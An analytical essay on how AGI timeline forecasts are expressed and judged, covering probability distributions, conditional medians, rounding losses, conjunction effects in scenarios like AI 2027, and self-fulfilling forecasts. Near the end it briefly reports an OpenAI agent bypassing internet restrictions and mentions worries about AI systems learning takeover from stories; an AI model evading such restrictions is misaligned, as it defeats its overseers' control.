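Someone who has studied AGI for a year could publish her conclusion as a date (2037), a curve that gives a probability for every year, a range (2030 to 2060), a phrase ("probably before 2050") or a story that ends with AGI arriving. Her evidence is the same in every case, but some of these are stronger claims and need more evidence. Taken literally, "2037" rules out every other year, while the range allows about thirty. The form also affects how easily other people can check the forecast and what they believe after reading it. A story can convince more readers than a probability does, even though the whole story is less likely to come true than its ending alone.

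### A date and the distribution behind it

A forecaster who publishes only a date leaves readers to guess how sure she is. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability curve into American presidential terms. The curve gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% in later terms. Kokotajlo's median, 2030, falls in the most likely term, but by his own numbers a government that prepared only for that term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

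Ord thinks an official who understood the curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. He admits that this summary undersells the curve, but he considers it much better than "four years". He also worries about what happens when a named year passes without AGI. Many people heard of 2027 through *AI 2027*, and if the year ends without AGI, they may dismiss everyone connected with the subject, including forecasters who never thought it was likely by then.

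Ord goes further and argues that everyone should have a broad distribution, because well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and the other is sure it will be between 2040 and 2060. Each spreads her probability evenly over her range. The middle 80% of the reader's own distribution should then run from about 2029 to 2056, which is wider than either forecaster's full range. To justify anything narrower, the reader needs a reason to think that one of them is more likely to be right.

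This is a good argument against adopting a favourite expert's narrow range, but it depends on trusting the experts about equally. A reader who finds a serious mistake in the second forecaster's model should give more weight to the first forecaster's, and the reader's own distribution will become narrower.

A wide distribution isn't necessarily cautious. Someone who spreads her probability for the arrival of AGI evenly over the next hundred years gives it only a 10% chance of arriving in the next ten. She is forecasting fairly confidently that AGI isn't close, though she may think she is only admitting ignorance.

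Wide distributions are also harder to prove wrong. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, so it includes both 2031 and 2110. A scorer can still compare him with a forecaster who gives a narrower distribution. She will score better than Ord if the AI arrives when she expected, and worse if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives only a date, the scorer must first guess how much probability the forecaster meant to put on the neighbouring years.

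### Medians that assume AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave two numbers, an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it does. Someone who remembers only "2050" will probably think the panel gave AGI even odds by then. But the median applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

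The unconditional median is the date by which AGI is 50% likely with no condition attached. If F is the share of the conditional distribution that falls before that date, then 0.8 × F = 0.5, so F is 62.5%. That date must therefore be later than the conditional median of 2050. If the second half of the conditional distribution were spread evenly over 2050 to 2100, the date would be about 2062. Most timelines put less probability on later decades, so the actual median is probably somewhat earlier.

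This calculation treats the panel as one person. The expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, so the institute would need each expert's pair of answers to calculate the panel's unconditional median exactly.

The gap between the conditional and unconditional medians grows as the chance of AGI ever being built falls. Suppose two people both publish a median of 2035 "if AGI is built", but one gives it a 95% chance of ever being built and the other 45%. The first gives AGI by 2035 a 47.5% chance, and the second gives it 22.5%. The second has no unconditional median, because she thinks AGI will probably never be built. Publishing a conditional date is fine as long as the probability of the condition appears beside it.

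### Turning numbers into words

In 1961 President Kennedy asked his Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They agreed among themselves that it had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report they wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean the odds were good.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tell this story and then measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when they use vague terms. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 political questions between 2011 and 2015, in tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research office. They then rescored the forecasts as if forecasters had been allowed only a few categories, replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its category.

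They tried several sets of categories. One was the intelligence agencies' official list of seven phrases, such as "even chance" and "almost certain". Another divided confidence into low, moderate and high. The crudest had only two categories, because a reader can learn little more from phrases like "we judge that" than that something is more likely than not. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, where a lower score is better.

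| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A few questions on which superforecasters had been almost perfect inflate their average losses. Their median losses of 1.7%, 55% and 142% are still far larger than anyone else's.

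Rounding hurts the best forecasters most because they can often be nearly certain and right. If an event has a 98% chance and the forecaster says so, her expected Brier score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. Rounding her forecast to 75%, the midpoint between 50% and 100%, adds (0.98 − 0.75)², or about 0.05, which makes her expected score almost four times as bad. For a forecaster who correctly says 60%, the same rounding raises the expected score only from 0.24 to 0.26.

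So the extra digits contained information about politics, even though the forecasters mostly relied on judgement rather than statistical models. Extreme forecasts by ordinary participants were an exception. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% or above 86% into seven equal categories, the forecasts of the whole group typically improved slightly, presumably because many forecasters had been too sure.

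The forecasts looked an average of only 76 days ahead, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether precision helps over several years. For a forecast such as AGI by 2035, moderate rounding would probably do little harm. If the right probability is 43% and a forecaster says 50%, her expected score gets only 2% worse, and a scorer would need more than 500 independent questions to detect the difference. Experts disagree with each other by much more than that seven-point gap. But when probabilities are small, using a word instead of a number can lose a lot of information, since "unlikely" might mean one in five or one in a thousand, and a planner might act on the first and ignore the second.

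A scorer could run the same test on anyone who makes many short-term forecasts about AI. If rounding a forecaster's probabilities to the nearest 10% doesn't change the score, readers can ignore the last digit of those probabilities.

### Ranges, Belief and Plausibility

Even if precise numbers improve scores, they can lead readers to overestimate what the forecaster knows, because a probability alone doesn't show how easily new evidence would change it. A person may give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to AGI arriving by 2040. She knows nearly everything relevant about the coin, and ten heads in a row wouldn't change her forecast for the next toss, but one surprising result from an AI company might move her AGI forecast to 70%.

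One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion by a set of probabilities, such as all those from 10% to 60%. Someone with that set would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by 2040, and would sell one for 60 cents or more, but wouldn't trade at prices in between. Defenders of precise probability object that if she thinks every value in the range is equally likely to be right, she should just report the midpoint, 35%. She can answer that she has no such view, because her evidence doesn't tell her how likely the different values are.

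Her range is an honest description of weak evidence, but it may not help someone who has to decide. If a retraining programme is worth its cost only when AGI by 2040 is at least 20% likely, an official can't tell from a range of 10–60% whether to fund it. The official could prepare for the top of the range, but that is a choice about how cautious to be, which the evidence doesn't settle. The range is also hard to score, because the forecasts within it would get very different scores.

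Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures to report alongside probability. He explains them with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. She can then give three different answers about the next roll:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. She knows of one star among six faces, so it is 1/6.
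- Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two faces are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- Probability, if she assumes that the hidden faces are like the ones she has seen, is 1/3.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the hidden faces. If she turned them over, all three answers would become the same number. Only the middle answer depends on an assumption about how likely each hidden face is to have a star. Laplace's rule would put that chance at 2/5, which would make the probability for the roll 37% instead of 33%.

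Lohn wants experts on AI risk to divide their opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% might therefore mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, in which case she thinks she knows all she needs to. She might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, in which case she has almost no evidence either way, and a policymaker would want to know that.

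The method becomes much less clear when an analyst combines several experts' opinions. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on how the analyst treats their conflict. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. One standard rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2% each. Another counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

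Lohn accepts that these varied results are an important shortcoming, and that experts' Belief numbers may be no more accurate than their probabilities. He mainly wants people to think and talk about risk more clearly. Another problem with using the measures as forecasts is that someone who reports a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 100% for AGI by 2040 can never be wrong, and many careful people might report something close to that.

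But the two questions he wants policymakers to ask are useful whatever measure they choose: how strong is the evidence for an outcome, and how strong is the evidence against it? An evidentialist would ask the same of any forecast. An expert who says 30% could answer each question in a sentence and add what news would change her number most.

### Why detailed stories sound likely

A story with twelve steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of happening as written. Because each step seems likely, readers can easily think the whole story is likely too.

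Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how strong this tendency is. They described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, is impossible to defend because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The rule it breaks also holds for belief functions like Lohn's, so a story can't have a higher Belief than any of its parts.

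Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, for a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the result, points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have read the first as "suspension without an invasion".

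The detail may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first hadn't considered. If so, it helped, and the first group's estimate was too low. But the question gave no evidence that an invasion was coming. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate how likely a cause and its effect are to happen together, they tend to be influenced by how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. Someone reading a story in which AI automates AI research and then becomes superintelligent may likewise judge whether superintelligence would follow from the automation, and forget to ask how likely the automation is.

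Stories also make an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps seem more probable than one that can happen in many unlikely ways. If ten independent problems, such as a war over Taiwan or a shortage of electricity, each had a 7% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2030, no single story of delay would sound convincing, but the chance of at least one causing a delay would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%.

Experts can mislead themselves in this way while writing scenarios. For research reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked specialists to think through detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada. They raised the probabilities of so many futures that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded specialists, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their numbers the most, perhaps because they found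 it easier to imagine each future.

Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also make its ending look too unlikely. The twelve-step story has a 28% chance of happening as told, but AGI could arrive by the same date in some other way. If there is a 30% chance of that when the story fails, the total chance of AGI by that date is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.3, or about 50%. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of twelve steps to AGI therefore has to show that every step is necessary.

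### What *AI 2027* asserts

*AI 2027* tells a story, with dated events, about a leading AI company called OpenBrain, its rivals and the American and Chinese governments. Near the end, the story splits into two branches, one in which the company races ahead and one in which it slows down. The AI Futures Project published its research on computing power, timelines and other subjects separately.

In Reboot's podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, an Anthropic researcher who studies AI's effects on society, complains that readers can't tell which parts of the story its creators would stand behind. She found it hard to connect particular claims with particular pieces of research, and thought the group sent mixed signals by stressing its forecasting skill while saying it wasn't committed to this scenario. She also asks why the group would focus readers'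 attention on one scenario if the uncertainty is enormous.

In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gives an example that supports her complaint. In his group's scenario, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo says the group asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked its best guess. He doesn't want anyone to read much into it. But the group stated Vance's victory as flatly as it stated what AI will be able to do, which it had spent months studying. A reader who hasn't heard the interview can't know that the claim about AI matters much more.

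Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of the story happening exactly as written is "extremely small". He calls it one branch of a tree of possible futures, and expects broad similarities between it and what actually happens. The claim is reasonable, but "broad similarities" are hard to score. Huang's interviewer predicts that if an event in the story doesn't happen on time, the story's defenders will say that the general trend still holds. The group has partly addressed this objection by publishing grades for its quantitative predictions. It could address it more fully by listing the twenty or so claims it cares about most, with a probability for each.

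Other critics object to arguing from stories at all, because a story can be coherent and false, and somebody can always write an equally coherent one with a different ending. They are right that coherence isn't evidence. Any support for *AI 2027* must come from the group's research, including the timelines model and its much-criticised accelerating curve. Readers who reject that research should gain no confidence from the story, and those who find the story silly still have to address the research.

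Kokotajlo's main defence of writing a forecast as a story is that having to say what happens next, year by year, forces writers to notice questions they had skipped. While writing an earlier scenario at OpenAI, he realised that if one company were far ahead, its rivals would have a reason to demand safety rules. In one of the group's war games, the players asked their imaginary AI systems to build reliable lie detectors. Leaders could use these to check whether another country was keeping a treaty, which might allow treaties that nobody would otherwise trust. A president could also use them to test his officials' loyalty, and in the game this led to a coup.

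Neither idea is evidence that these things will happen. But someone who had put the chance of an AI treaty at 2% because they thought nobody could enforce it would have a reason to reconsider that estimate. Writing can also expose contradictions. A forecaster who expects AI to replace most programmers in 2028 and also expects AI companies' revenue to stay flat will have trouble describing that year, because she has to explain why customers pay so little for all that work.

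Kokotajlo suggests that two people who disagree should each write a short story with dates, a few pages long, and look for the first point where the stories differ. They then know what they disagree about and roughly when they will find out who was right. Despite their criticism, Huang and her interviewer think a bare probability on a prediction market gives readers even less, and the interviewer concedes that *AI 2027* at least shows a pathway.

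Tetlock's result is a reason for caution about this defence, because his specialists were also thinking carefully about detailed futures and their forecasts became less consistent. The defence and the result are compatible if a forecaster uses stories to find things she has overlooked and estimates probabilities separately afterwards. She should list mutually exclusive outcomes, including "something else", and make sure their probabilities add up to 100%.

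A forecaster who tells only her likeliest story can also mislead readers about her dates. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that nothing serious goes wrong and AGI arrives in 2027, and a 10% chance for each of seven different delays that would put it in the 2030s. The fast story is three times as likely as any other, so it is the natural one to write. Yet she thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will come later, and her median date is in the 2030s. Similarly, by the time the group published *AI 2027*, its main story had AGI arriving earlier than Kokotajlo's median date.

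### Scenarios as possibilities

Scenario writers can avoid most of these problems by claiming only that their stories are possible. In "What's the Worst Case?" (2010), which is mainly about climate change, the philosopher Gregor Betz argued that scientists who can't justify probabilities should report possibilities instead. He thought they should tell readers which outcomes they have shown to be possible and which they just haven't ruled out. Reporting only the first kind may leave out the worst outcomes, while including the second without saying so may alarm people about things that can't happen.

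Most of the dramatic scenarios for AI describe events that nobody has ruled out or shown to be possible. For example, nobody has shown whether AI could make decades of scientific progress in a year. But researchers have seen AI write most of a company's code, so a story in which that happens at other companies describes something known to be possible. *AI 2027* contains both kinds of event, and readers would benefit from knowing where it moves from one to the other.

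A claim that an outcome is possible is much easier to support than a probability, but it tells a reader much less. One story is enough to show that an outcome deserves some thought, but planners usually write several to show how varied the future could be. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes building each scenario from different assumptions about technology, society and regulation, so that people consider a range of futures. Kokotajlo wanted more branches for the same reason, but his group's contest for other people's scenarios drew only about 15 entries, and he thought most were poor.

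Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat a possible crisis over Taiwan. Planners may never agree on how probable the crisis is, but they prepare because it is plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle without preparation. On this view, a ministry can use an early date for AGI even if it thinks the date is probably wrong, by working out what it would need if AGI arrived by then and which of those things it lacks.

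Acting on a scenario, like other ways of acting without an agreed probability, works best for cheap measures. An expensive measure that helps only if AGI arrives before 2030 could be worth its cost if the chance is 40% but not if it is 1%, and people could call the scenario plausible at either probability.

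## Forecasts that change what they predict

If a forecast leads a government to prepare for AGI or an investor to pay for more chips, it may change when AGI arrives. Astronomers don't have this problem, because predicting an eclipse doesn't change when it happens.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people believed it. In one example from the sociologist Robert Merton's "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. They all try to withdraw their money, the bank can't repay everyone at once, and it fails. A forecast is self-defeating if it turns out wrong because people believed it, as when a road stays clear because drivers heard it would be jammed and chose another one.

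In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the economist Palacio-Vera (2023) explains the difference between self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts by how people respond to each other. Depositors in a bank run do what they expect others to do, while drivers avoiding a jam do the opposite. A forecast that AGI is near could have both effects, since a company may speed up to beat its rivals and a government may restrict training.

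### Correct forecasts that people react to

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it, if the forecaster allows for the reaction.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year if nobody publishes a forecast. The higher the published probability p, the more precautions people take, so that the true chance becomes 0.3 − 0.25p. If a forecaster announces 30%, the precautions cut the chance to 22.5%, and her forecast is too high. If she announces 22.5% instead, people take fewer precautions and the chance is 24.4%. The only forecast that is still correct after she publishes it is the solution of

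p = 0.3 − 0.25p,

which is 24%.

Let R(p) be the true chance of an event once people have heard a forecast of p. A public forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so if R has no sudden jumps, its graph must meet the line y = p somewhere from p = 0 to p = 1. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. Herbert Simon used it the same year to show that a pollster could publish a correct election forecast even if voters reacted to it.

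If R does jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government will ban a dangerous technology if the published chance of disaster is 20% or more. The true chance is 5% with the ban and 30% without it. Any forecast of 20% or more is too high, and any lower forecast is too low. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan 1980) found that a correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg 1986) argued that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

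A forecaster also has to find the correct number. Palacio-Vera points out that this requires knowing a great deal, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the public reacted only half as strongly to the cyberattack forecast, the correct figure would be 26.7% instead of 24%.

When a forecast is self-fulfilling, more than one number may be correct. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, and a 95% chance if it is higher. A forecaster could announce either 2% or 95% and be right. She can't use her evidence about the bank to choose between them, because the bank's chance of failing depends on which one she announces.

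These effects also mean that a proper scoring rule may not reward honesty, because the proof that it does assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event. In the cyberattack example, a forecaster who announces the correct 24% has an expected Brier score of 0.182. If she announces 28%, the true chance falls to 23% and her expected score improves to 0.180. People respond to her exaggerated forecast by making the attack less likely, and rarer events are easier to predict. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, analyses AI systems whose predictions affect the world in this way.

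### Moore's law as a target

The best-known technological example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He predicted that the trend would continue for ten years, taking chips from about 60 components to about 64,000. In the 1997 Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, he said that the industry had followed the curve better than he could have imagined, and that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they spent the money needed to do so.

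There is good evidence that the forecast influenced the industry's plans. Sarma and colleagues report that the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology road maps, which helped companies and governments coordinate their investment. Moore thought the forecast also helped Japanese manufacturers become formidable competitors in memory chips, because they could see where the industry was going.

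It is much less clear how much the forecast sped up progress. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven asks whether the improvement would have happened anyway. Belief in the forecast couldn't sustain the original pace, since Moore changed his forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years. Many of the 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied, which include beer, also improved fairly steadily, and brewers presumably had no famous price forecast to follow. Moore's law probably helped companies decide when to spend and how much, while physics and cost limited what the spending could achieve.

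A date for AGI is less useful as a target than Moore's law. A chip company could read from Moore's curve roughly how many components its next product needed, but an AI company can't work out from a forecast of AGI by 2030 what to build in 2027. Benchmark trends are more like Moore's law, because a developer can aim for the score the trend predicts for its next model.

### The evidence for AI

Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic AGI forecasts drive funding and attract talent, which may speed up development. This is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Optimism and investment could also rise together because the same new model impressed both forecasters and investors. Better evidence would be an investor's records showing that a forecast changed a decision, or a law whose drafters cited a forecast.

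Some evidence suggests that politicians pay attention to such forecasts. Vice President Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on reporting by *The Guardian*. That doesn't show that the scenario changed American policy, or even that Vance agreed with it.

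Money also can't make every forecast come true. Huang gives venture capital as an example of self-fulfilling hype, in which excitement about a product attracts investment that helps it win the market. This works best when the product is already possible. Encouraged by optimistic forecasts, governments have spent billions on fusion research over many decades, but no commercial fusion power station exists. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, confident investors will fund more attempts to find it but can't guarantee that one succeeds.

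### Huang and Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*

When *AI 2027* came out, Huang wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that the forecasters' credentials made the scenario seem almost inevitable, especially to people who hadn't thought much about AI. She wanted the forecasters to show where people could still change the outcome. According to Reboot, a friend of hers who worked on AI safety had found the scenario discouraging.

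Kokotajlo replied that his group didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted it would have much influence of that kind. He planned to publish recommendations later, and thought they would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to fix things privately. Huang thought Kokotajlo underestimated his influence and should have waited until the recommendations were ready. More than a year later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had recently published *AI 2040: Plan A* and a post on domestic regulation.

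In his interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo took the risk more seriously. He worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* to raise money, and would cite competition with China to justify cutting corners on safety. But he thought they would find other excuses without it, and that the public needed to know about the danger. He compared staying silent to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling no one for fear that the driver will accelerate.

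His defence depends on the scenario affecting the public more than it affects companies. That could be true, because companies already have strong reasons to build AI quickly while many other people have barely thought about it. But nobody has measured either effect. If companies sped up and the public only became resigned, Huang would have been right about the consequences.

Kokotajlo was less worried that AI systems trained on stories like his might learn to take over. He agreed that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but said that a system whose safety depended on this shouldn't be trusted.

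### Véliz on predictions as commands

In her book *Prophecy* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader argument about power, drawing on J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, something a person does by speaking, such as making a promise. In McBrien, Véliz and Patja (2026), *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz*, she says that many predictions sound like descriptions but are veiled commands. Even "it will rain tomorrow" can mean "take your umbrella". She thinks predictions about people are more dangerous than predictions about things, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but a rating agency that predicts trouble for a country can cause it by scaring off investors.

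She applies this to technology executives in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026). An executive who predicts that his product will transform the world is selling it, and people who believe him may help make the prediction true by buying it. She describes people who believe such predictions uncritically as "obeying in advance". The podcast notes for The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets* give the example of an executive who says AI will be doing your job next year. If employers believe him and reorganise around AI, some workers may lose their jobs before anyone knows whether AI can do the work.

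Véliz is right that a forecast can direct people, but it can also describe the future accurately or inaccurately. A doctor who says "you will lose your sight without this operation" is urging the patient to have it and also making a claim that other doctors can check. Austin came to think that stating a fact is a speech act too, so calling a forecast a speech act doesn't distinguish it from a report of yesterday's temperature. *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026), El Español's review of the book, calls her comparison between ancient oracles and modern prediction ambitious but debatable. Véliz does accept scientific prediction where it is appropriate, and checks a weather app every day.

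A forecast can change events even when no evidence supports it, as an anecdote in Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms* shows. King Louis XI of France planned to have his astrologer killed, but first asked him how long he would live. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, so Louis let him live. The astrologer had no evidence for his prediction, but it saved his life.

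A forecast can also be justified but wrong to publish. An auditor may have excellent evidence that a bank will fail, yet announcing it on television could cause a panic that ruins people whom an orderly rescue would have protected. Her forecast would be just as justified if she gave it privately to a regulator. Similarly, Huang's objection is a reason for Kokotajlo to have presented his forecast differently, but it doesn't show that his dates were wrong. Kokotajlo's cliff comparison is an argument for publishing the forecast and isn't evidence that the forecast is correct.

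A forecaster's influence matters to whether her forecast is justified when it changes the probability of the outcome she predicts. An evidentialist would expect a forecaster with a large audience to account for its likely reaction, as she would for any other relevant evidence. If several forecasts would each come true once published, as in the bank example, the forecaster can't choose between them on evidence alone and has to consider which outcome would be better.

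### Warnings that people heed

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 60% chance, governments respond with strict rules, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Her forecast looks wrong, even if the rules worked. Someone who issued a baseless warning could also claim that it had prevented a disaster, and the absence of a catastrophe can't show which of them is right.

Comparing places that reacted differently to a forecast can help in judging it. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that many computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Companies spent heavily on repairs, and there were few serious failures. But Italy and some other countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the warnings were exaggerated. The comparison isn't perfect, because those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

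It is much better to state the condition beforehand. The forecaster could say that the chance is 60% without new rules and 10% with them, and define which rules would count. This also avoids the fixed-point problem, since "60% without new rules" can remain correct even if the announcement leads governments to adopt them. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for another reason. An official who hears only "20%" doesn't know whether any available policy would change it.

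### When the condition fails

Scorers usually cancel a conditional forecast if its condition isn't met. That is fair for a single forecast, but someone who always chose unlikely conditions would rarely be proved wrong. Forecasters can largely solve this by also giving a probability for the condition and a forecast for the case where it isn't met. For example, a forecaster might give a slowdown a 30% chance, and AGI by 2030 a 10% chance with the slowdown and a 50% chance without it. A scorer can then score the 30% and the 10% if the slowdown happens, or the 30% and the 50% if it doesn't.

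The forecast dates that the AI Futures Project published on 16 August 2026 were "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader, open-ended pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents involving its own AI agents, so they aren't evidence that forecasts slow AI down.

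Read literally, the August condition failed almost immediately. It would probably have failed anyway, because any company that delays a model for a week of safety tests is moving slower than is technically feasible. The November update by Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is easier to apply. A two-week pause at one company presumably isn't substantial, while an open-ended pause at several leading companies probably would be. The November forecast also came after these pauses, so only later pauses could excuse a miss.

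Even a real slowdown can explain only some forecasting errors. If the leading companies stopped all work on AI for three months, that could explain a delay of about three months, but not one of five years. A slowdown also can't explain progress that was faster than forecast, so METR's November estimate of the pace at Anthropic counts against the August forecasts despite the pauses.

Results from before the slowdown also count. The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 before any of these pauses, so the events of August 2026 don't change how accurate those predictions were. Readers can also test the assumptions behind a forecast date at companies that keep working, for instance by checking whether AI's effect on programmers' speed grows as quickly there as Kokotajlo expected.

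A long enough halt in AI training would leave a forecast's date untested. If governments stopped advanced training from 2027 to 2035, nobody would find out whether a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise have arrived in 2027. Readers would have to judge the forecast by how its earlier predictions turned out and by the reasons its forecasters gave.
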